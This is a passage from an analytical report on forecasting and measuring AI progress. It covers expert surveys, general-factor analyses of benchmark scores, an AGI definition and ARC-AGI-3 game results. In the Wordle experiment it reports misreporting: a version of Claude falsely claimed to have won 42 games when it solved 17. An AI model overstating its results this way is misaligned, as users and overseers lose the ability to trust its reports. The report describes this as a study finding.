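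The pattern is suggestive, but the sample is small. Poker also requires action, and AI achieved it on schedule. Levermore counted only public achievements, and laboratories may have lost interest in Angry Birds, as Narayanan would point out. Some of Levermore's verdicts are also debatable. Three months after ChatGPT appeared, he counted open-ended questions as solved but not the high-school essay, and he gave a range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks achieved.

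### Later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its broadest question is about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents to the first survey gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. The forecast moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts published the latest answers, which date from December 2024, in September 2026.

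The dates themselves are not very reliable. When AI Impacts asked the 2024 respondents when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years after the date given for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. These answers are inconsistent, because a machine that could do every task could also do every job. The 2016 survey had the same problem, with medians of 40 and 90 years. The consistent shift toward earlier dates is more informative, since AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical. However, only 10 percent of the researchers it contacted in 2024 replied, and those at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 round for response bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

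The 2023 survey also contains forecasts about agency, though it doesn't use the word. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that its 2,778 respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could, without help, build a payment-processing site from scratch and download and fine-tune a language model. Both tasks take many steps and require a system to find and correct its own mistakes, though they are also digital and fairly easy to check. The researchers evidently thought this kind of agency could well arrive within a few years.

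Other surveys also show little agreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. The paper adds that nobody has a track record of predicting general AI, so nobody can check whose probabilities are well calibrated.

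The Forecasting Research Institute is building such a record with a long-running expert panel called LEAP. In 2026 the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is good evidence about tasks with checkable answers, which make up most benchmarks, but weaker evidence about work that no program can score. The panel's broader questions also need careful reading. According to a correction in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a figure of 23 percent for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 was the share of panelists that the average expert expected to describe the world that way, not the scenario's probability.

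Accuracy over a single year doesn't settle the long-term disagreement either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results slightly less well than people who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about whether a system with those scores could hold a job.

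### Erdil's own record

Erdil has made enough dated predictions for others to score him. In a debate in November 2023, he thought that gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad might take about twice as long as it did, and in his conversation with Barnett he admitted he had been too pessimistic about mathematics. This error limits how much credit his theory deserves. Contest mathematics is new in evolutionary terms and people differ enormously in their talent for it, so the argument he published in December 2024 implied that AI would master it early. By then, however, he had already seen rapid progress in both mathematics and programming, and most of the theory's successes are explanations of what had already happened.

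He told Barnett that he had also underestimated the AI companies' revenue. In 2023 he thought the leading laboratories might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years, but by 2025 he expected this in 2028 or 2029. He considered this mistake more important than the one about mathematics because revenue measures how useful the systems are. He shortened his median estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

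His forecast for full human-level AI comes from a calculation in the March 2025 essay. Nobody knows how much computation it will take to discover algorithms as good as the brain's. Erdil assumed it would take between 10³⁰ operations, the most the field could already have used, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done. He gave every factor of ten in that range the same probability. He expected the field's total to grow by a factor of 1,000 by 2030, which covers 3 of the 15 factors of ten and gives a 20 percent chance of discovering such algorithms by then. He halved this to 10 percent to allow for doubts about the model, but thought the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can compensate for worse algorithms with more computation. In the conversation with Barnett he said about 15 percent.

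Barnett argued that AI mastered game-playing in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s and mathematics in the mid-2020s, so if only three or four such domains remain, it might master the last within 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that computing power had grown by about nine orders of magnitude over the same period and couldn't keep growing at that pace. That is roughly three orders per domain, and his own figure for growth by 2030 would be enough for just one more. He agreed that AI would probably master another domain by then, but guessed that it would be long documents or combined text, images and sound rather than agency.

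That guess fits poorly with his essay, which warns against judging future AI by what it can do now. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil defends the guess by saying that he saw no clear trend in agency to extrapolate, so he had to rely on the evolutionary argument. He also said he would change his mind if models improved rapidly on an agency benchmark he could trust, or suddenly became competent at Pokémon games, especially ones for which they had never read a walkthrough.

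## Test scores: whether models have one general ability

A model that scores higher than its rivals on mathematics tests usually scores higher in law, history and programming too. This pattern is evidence against the assumption that machines acquire abilities one at a time, which Barnett and Erdil make when they argue about which domain AI will master next. If a single ability explains the pattern, whatever improves it should eventually make models better agents too. But if developers have to build every skill separately, agency could lag until someone works out how to train it.

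### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, underlies all the scores. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In people, the correlation between two cognitive tests averages 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

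Suppose many models take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. The statistician first rescales each test so that its variance, a measure of how much the scores spread out, is 1. The total variance is then 3. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, with the rule that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The tests are interchangeable in this example, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is

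(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

where the 6 is there because each of the three pairs counts twice. The first component therefore carries 2.6/3, or 87 percent, of the variance. The other two carry about 7 percent each. If the tests were unrelated, each component would carry a third.

Factor analysis is a related method that starts from an assumption about where the scores come from:

score = λg + e

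Here g is a general factor common to all the tests, λ is how strongly a given test depends on it, and e is the part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. In the example λ is √0.8, or 0.89, and the general factor explains λ², or 80 percent, of the variance. This is lower than 87 percent because the first component also includes some of the variance specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

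### The first studies of models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 LLMs, dating from 2020 to early 2023, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors fitted the scores better than one. Comprehension explained 33 percent of the variance, predicting text 31 percent and reasoning 17 percent, which total 82 percent before rounding. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50), which counts against the view that there is only one ability to improve.

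However, 29 models is a small sample, and the statistical fit was poor. The reasoning factor also depended heavily on two versions of one OpenAI model, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04.

Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, after removing near-duplicates from an initial set of 3,862. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 percent in people. A weaker second factor covered knowledge and reading.

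The general factor may look stronger in models than in people because the tests were so similar. None of them involved spatial reasoning, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were barely separate tests. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, partly because LLMs may be showing what they have already learned (achievement) more than an ability to solve new problems.

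The *ADELE technical blog*, from an AI evaluation project, treats the disagreement over whether there are three factors or one as a sign that researchers don't yet have a suitable set of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble theirs. Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests require. In both studies the models answered questions or processed text, so neither study could have shown whether agency is a separate factor.

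### Size or ability

A general factor in test scores describes how models differ from each other, but it doesn't show that each model has one general ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, height, vocabulary and running speed all correlate because they increase with age, even though they don't depend on a single ability. Models similarly differ in size and training, so a larger and better-trained LLM would probably be better at both history and algebra, even if it did them in completely separate parts of the network.

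Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, checked how much of the pattern comes from model size. Scores on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard had an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. Ordinary factor analysis of the same scores gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance. Kearns regards this factor as a stand-in for size, and reports that a method that takes size into account replaces it with two large factors of 41 and 36 percent.

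The second result is less convincing than the first. The new method also put the scores on a curved scale, to allow for guessing at the bottom and perfect marks at the top. When Kearns used the curved scale but left size out, the factors were almost the same, at 41 and 37 percent. The rescaling therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. Size accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in that factor, so it explains a good part of why scores rise together. The remaining correlation of 0.48 could come from a common ability or from better training data, which parameter counts don't measure.

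### Epoch's second dimension

Newer models show the same pattern. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks with enough models in common. It reports 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although its methods notes swap the two figures. Epoch warns that release dates inflate these correlations. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

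Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* runs a principal component analysis on scores from benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explains about half the variance. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look a little more orderly than they are.

The second component is much smaller, and only borderline significant when compared with random data. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model does office work, operates a desktop computer or builds a factory in a video game, and negative weights to tests of video and visual prediction and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. An Epoch researcher first described it as being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague who looked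 at the same list said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

The second component only describes a model's profile relative to its overall level, so it does not show that agency is a separate faculty. Suppose an office-work test has a weight of 0.2 on the first component and 0.4 on the second. An old model that scores 0 on the first component and 1 on the second gets 0.4 on the test. A new model that scores 5 and −1 gets 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, so it does better at office work despite being at the "non-agentic" end of the second component.

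Several tests that require action also have substantial weights on the first component. Balrog, in which models play games, has a weight of 0.27, and SWE-bench Verified, in which they repair real software, has 0.23, compared with 0.30 for GPQA diamond, a set of hard science questions. In these data, skill at pursuing an assigned goal mostly rises along with everything else, though the second component indicates that a company can raise or lower this skill somewhat by choosing what to train for. These scores are not evidence about endogenous goals, because the tester supplies the goal every time.

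Epoch's researcher gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The researcher takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

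Andrew Ng's letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes, from inside the industry, progress that depends on training for particular tasks. He writes that an LLM trained on the whole public web still struggles to use simple websites reliably, so developers build many simulated environments where it can practice a narrow set of tasks. A person needs much less practice and can apply it much more widely. Ng still expects rapid progress, with some help from whatever general learning does occur.

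The difference matters for the difficulty claim because in a deep world, agents should improve as models improve, without special effort, while in a contingent world, agency is only as hard to achieve as the practice environments are to build. Epoch's researcher suggests testing which world we are in by checking whether scores on a benchmark of something unusual follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. Interactive games with unstated rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, are one attempt to get around this problem.

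### A definition with ten parts

Researchers can also test a single model against a list of human abilities, without using correlations. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The list has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and only a score of 100 counts as general intelligence.

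| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
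| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile no healthy person has. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. They say that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

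They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to hide a weakness. The main example is putting a whole history into the prompt, so that working memory substitutes for long-term memory. They expect this to fail on work that builds up context over days or weeks. Whether a contortion should count as an ability depends on what is being tested. Stored notes don't give the network itself a memory, but someone who wants to know if the meeting agent can resume a job on Thursday needs to test it with its notes.

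The total of 57 is for a model from August 2025. A year later, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the project has published no score for the models of 2026. Anyone can score these models, since the framework is a set of task descriptions and people grade the answers by hand, but two graders might disagree.

The ten abilities include almost no agency. Planning and adaptation are each worth 1 point out of 100, and GPT-5 got only the point for planning. Hendrycks and colleagues test adaptation with a card game in which the player has to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". They list "self-sustaining AI", which could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself, separately and say it might arrive before or after general intelligence.

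*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits this definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling at a few convenient ones. The definition leaves out autonomous agency, but the paper finds it unclear whether performing when prompted is enough. The definition also requires a system to cover many domains, but not to cope with conditions unlike those in training.

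Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from a similar definition but think LLMs already meet it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 a little over halfway there. The two groups could agree on every score and still reach different conclusions, because Chen and colleagues excuse individual gaps. The ten-part definition seems too strict, since a blind historian would lose most of the 10 points for vision and so fall short of general intelligence. The models' lack of memory is harder to excuse, because people rely on memory for nearly everything they do.

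### Where breadth stands in late 2026

The broadest running measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score, so it can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. On Epoch's list of record-setting models, GPT-4 has a value of 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has 162. The uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5's value is 159 to 166, which includes the values of several rival models. Epoch's September page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model a value of 167.

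Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 doesn't represent the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The index can show that a newer model scores higher across the board, but a steady rise in points doesn't establish that ability is rising steadily. The index also can't support the idea of intelligence without agency, because it includes tests of agentic work along with the science questions. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the organization began tracking more agentic tests that summer.

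Exam writers have struggled to keep academic exams hard for language models. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in early 2025 and covers graduate-level work in the sciences, mathematics and the humanities. The University of Sydney (2026) reports that GPT-4o initially scored 2.7 percent and o1, then OpenAI's most powerful model, scored 8 percent. But the organizers had tested every question on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly. This filter largely explains the low initial scores, so they are a poor guide to how much the models of early 2025 knew.

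Scores have risen the most in mathematics. When Epoch launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version with 43 problems, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated. Epoch's update dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, but errors in the old version can't account for a gap that large.

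On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Those results are only claims until mathematicians have read them. If a good share of the results hold up, they would bear on the superhuman tier of Chen and colleagues' scheme, but they would add depth in only one domain, the one where answers are easiest to check.

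### Leaks, flawed tests and uneven performance

Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review, gives several reasons to distrust scores like these. The first is that test questions leak into training data. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Leaks could also make a general factor look stronger than it is, because if some developers train on more leaked material than others, their models will do better on many unrelated tests at once.

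Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions, or replacing them with similar ones, to see whether the score drops. Problems not published before the test are a better safeguard, and new theorems are better still, since no answer exists to leak. The objection is therefore much stronger against old public benchmarks than against a computer-checked proof of something nobody had proved before, where it is weak.

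A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a network that learned to recognize malignant skin lesions partly from the rulers in the photographs, because doctors had more often measured the malignant ones. Tests designed for people can be less informative about models, because they rely on links between skills that were found in studies of people. People who pass a bar exam usually have other skills that it doesn't check, such as remembering what a client said last week. An LLM that has read thousands of law books may pass and still lack those skills, as GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory illustrate.

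Her main complaint is that models are uneven even within one kind of problem. In one arithmetic problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found that models did well on the original problems, but adding irrelevant details like this one made all the models they tested perform substantially worse. Those models are now old, so the result can't show how current ones would do. It does show that a good average score can hide this kind of unevenness.

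Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure this directly and stop looking for a single intelligence behind the scores. They arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and let ψ(h) be the share that a model solves at each level. The spread of its successes is

S = √( ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh )

where h̄ is the average difficulty of what it solves, and they define generality as 1/S. Take ten levels of difficulty and two models that each solve half of them. One solves levels 1 to 5, for a generality of 0.32. The other solves only the odd levels, for 0.16. Their averages are identical, but a user can predict where the first will fail.

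A model that solved all ten levels would have a generality of only 0.11, the lowest of the three, because its successes are spread over the whole range. The formula is therefore useful for comparing models of about the same ability and misleading otherwise. It also requires someone to rank the tasks by difficulty. If the ranking is based on what people find hard, a model may look erratic when it is consistent by some other standard that nobody has worked out.

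That defense does little to help someone who relies on an agent. A person who asks a chatbot questions can learn which kinds it gets wrong and take those elsewhere. An agent on a long job has to handle whatever comes up. If the job needs ten different skills, an agent that lacks one of them will fail, even if its average across the ten is high.

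## Experiments in unfamiliar interactive environments

Some experiments test LLMs in unfamiliar environments that, unlike most exam questions, don't provide all the necessary information at the start. The model has to discover the rules by acting, remember what happened and change its plan when a guess turns out wrong. In the hardest of these experiments, it must also work out what the goal is.

The results bear on the disagreement between Gwern and Constantin over whether LLM agents can maintain a goal in unfamiliar conditions.

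### When to stop exploring

The simplest test of exploration is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. Suppose one machine pays a dollar on 60 percent of plays and the other on 40 percent. A player has 100 plays and doesn't know which machine is better. Playing the less promising machine may cost money, but it is the only way to find out whether that machine is really worse.

A greedy player tries each machine once, then always picks the one with the higher average payout so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the good machine pays nothing on its first play and the bad one pays a dollar. The good machine's average is now 0, and the bad machine's average can never fall that low because it has already paid once. The player therefore uses the bad machine for the remaining 98 plays and never learns that the other is better. On average, the player earns about $20 less over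 those plays than the good machine would have paid.

A standard remedy is to give each machine a bonus for being little known. The player picks the machine with the highest value of

average + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of plays so far and n is the number on that machine. Suppose that after 20 plays the bad machine has paid 8 times out of 19 and the good one has paid nothing on its single play. The bad machine's value is 0.42 + 0.56 = 0.98 and the good machine's is 0 + 2.45, so the player gives the good machine another chance.

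Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave problems like this to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with the history of earlier plays in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned in writing and outside software had condensed the history into totals and averages for each machine. In most other setups, the model often stopped trying the best machine after a few early plays.

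*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), by Schmied and colleagues, tested separately whether a model knows the right strategy and whether it follows it. They had Gemma 2, a fairly small model from Google, write out the bonus rule, calculate the values and then act on them. The model's reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time. But when it was correct, the model still picked the machine with the best average so far in 58 percent of cases, and the one its own calculation favored in only 21 percent. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. Reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning made it explore more and narrowed the gap, which suggests that it lacked practice at acting on its conclusions more than some special faculty.

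The models in both studies were much weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages don't apply to current systems. The distinction between failing to work out the right action and working it out but doing something else is still useful, because the two failures need different remedies.

### Knowing the walkthrough

Longer games gave similar results at first. BALROG (Paglieri et al., 2024) tests models on six games, from simple navigation to NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. Models from that year made some progress in the easier games but almost none in NetHack. They could explain that rotten food is dangerous in NetHack but sometimes ate it anyway. Several models played worse when they received images of the game.

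Mecattaf and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs control of an agent in Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory that recreates experiments on animal cognition. The agent has to reach food, which may be behind a barrier or may have rolled out of sight. LLMs completed some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmarks found that scores on BALROG mostly rise with a model's general ability, so current models very probably score higher on it. The comparison with children used 2024 models, so it doesn't establish how a 2026 model would do.

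A failure to act on knowledge can have ordinary causes. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) tested a version of Claude that could operate a computer. They had it play Wordle, in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. Claude solved 17 of 63 puzzles and falsely claimed to have won 42. In one game it entered WALK, which is too short, and then typed MASH without deleting WALK, so the screen showed WALKM. The game ignored everything Claude typed after that, but Claude went on to propose MATCH and HAPPY and announced that HAPPY had won.

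Perez-Cruz and Shin then removed parts of the task. A chatbot version of Claude solved 34 puzzles when they gave it a clear screenshot of the board after each guess, and OpenAI's o1 played excellently when it received accurate feedback. Choosing words was therefore not the main difficulty. Claude often misread the colors of the letters, which is a failure of perception. It also couldn't recover from an invalid entry and carried on after the screen had stopped changing. This is closer to a failure of agency, because Claude never checked whether its actions had any effect.

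Pokémon became the best-known example of the gap between knowing about a game and being able to play it. Claude's training data included many walkthroughs of Pokémon Red, and Erdil and Barnett thought in early 2025 that a person stuck in the game could have gotten good advice from it. When Claude played the game itself, it took about 72 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, an early cave. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 with a harness that supplied information about the game as text, so it didn't have to rely on what it could see on the screen.

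Later models need less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only images of the screen. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says that Claude Fable 5 also finished FireRed, with a harness that took screenshots. These runs are good evidence that the gap between knowing a walkthrough and following it has shrunk, but weaker evidence about exploration, because online guides give the location of everything in FireRed. Erdil had said he would be more impressed if a model completed a Pokémon game with no known walkthrough. GPT-5.6 Sol came a little closer to this when it won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ended, although that data could have included a great deal about the first Slay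 the Spire.

### Games without instructions

Erdil's condition is easier to meet with games that nobody outside a testing center has played. The ARC Prize Foundation made 135 of them for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark it launched in March 2026. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The foundation's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to produce its own examples by playing.

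*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the games, describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and bounce off each other, and that some objects pursue goals.

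Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers specified that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they tolerated lucky wins on the first level. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate programs.

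Nobody tells the model how to win, so it has to find out. The paper calls this "goal-setting" and describes it as a cornerstone of autonomy, but that overstates what the games require, because the tester assigns the goal in the standard prompt: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to discover what counts as winning in each game, which it could do perfectly without any goals of its own. The games still fairly test Constantin's argument, because the model has to apply the word "win" to a world that nobody has described to it.

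### What people scored

The foundation set its standard by testing members of the public in San Francisco. They came for 90-minute sessions, received $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they finished, and had not seen any of the games before. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

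That rule is the basis for the foundation's claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games, but the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

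A forum comment in *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between 100 percent for people and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose measures that would produce it. This is a fair criticism of the contrast, because a single person who played all 135 games would not score 100 percent, whereas each AI score comes from one system attempting a whole set. It is a much weaker criticism of comparisons between models, which all face the same standard.

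### How efficiency enters the score

A player can finish a level by understanding it or by trying everything. To separate the two, the foundation counts actions, meaning moves that affect the game. Reasoning between moves is free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level that the model completes:

level score = (human baseline / model's actions)²

The human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. Because the ratio is squared, a model that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. The example below is an invented game of six levels in which the model finishes the first five.

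| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 200 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to 4.34 and the weights sum to 21, so the model scores 4.34/21, or 21 percent, for a game in which it completed five of six levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

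A model gets only a little extra credit for beating the human baseline on a level, so one shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere. ARC Prize also stops a run when the model has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, since finishing the level would then earn at most 4 percent.

A low score on this scale is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may never have got past the tutorials or may have completed many levels inefficiently. A score near 100 is much clearer, because to reach it a model must finish almost everything about as efficiently as the median person who succeeded.

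### The results in 2026

At the launch in March, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40 percent and GPT-5.4 with 0.20 percent. These models could pass a bar exam, but a much simpler program had already done better on an early version of the test. In the summer of 2025 the foundation held a competition with three hidden games, and the winner scored 12.58 percent. It was a small network with no language ability that learned by trial and error which actions would change the picture. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the games were different, but at that stage a program that explored systematically seems to have got further than the language models.

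The scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5, which had completed five public games that no model had beaten before. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. All these scores are for the semi-private set of 55 games, which the foundation keeps unpublished for testing commercial models.

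In the Provider Adapter runs at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model "understands" how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models began to finish the games. The models still cost more than people. The 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

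Astra kept notes on objects, positions and rules in a shorthand it invented as it played. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", lists changes to two mechanisms in the order it planned to make them. In a separate experiment that allowed it to write programs, Astra wrote one to find its way through a maze, another to handle guards and a third to predict where patrols would move. A fourth compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen. Sutton complained that LLMs can't be surprised by what happens. Checking predictions in this way is a functional version of surprise, though Sutton would point out that Astra's parameters stayed the same throughout.

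Other developers have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 99.09 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2. The list doesn't include the harness, but its score of 99.95 percent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100 probably come from the same kind of test.

The same list shows that doing well on the static puzzles doesn't guarantee doing well in the games.

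| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 (static puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, score almost the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Some of that difference may come from the harness, and squaring makes clumsy players look worse than they are. But a model can evidently be good at inferring a rule from examples someone else chose and poor at finding the rule by acting. This is the best experimental support for intelligence without agency. The strongest models showed this gap for only a few months, and as of late 2026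 it appears mainly in smaller or cheaper ones.

### How unfamiliar the games were

A high score is good evidence of exploration only if the games were new to the model. The foundation has reason to be wary, because it thinks developers trained models on its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. Each color in those puzzles has a number. The evidence is that Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only the numbers and didn't mention the benchmark or the colors.

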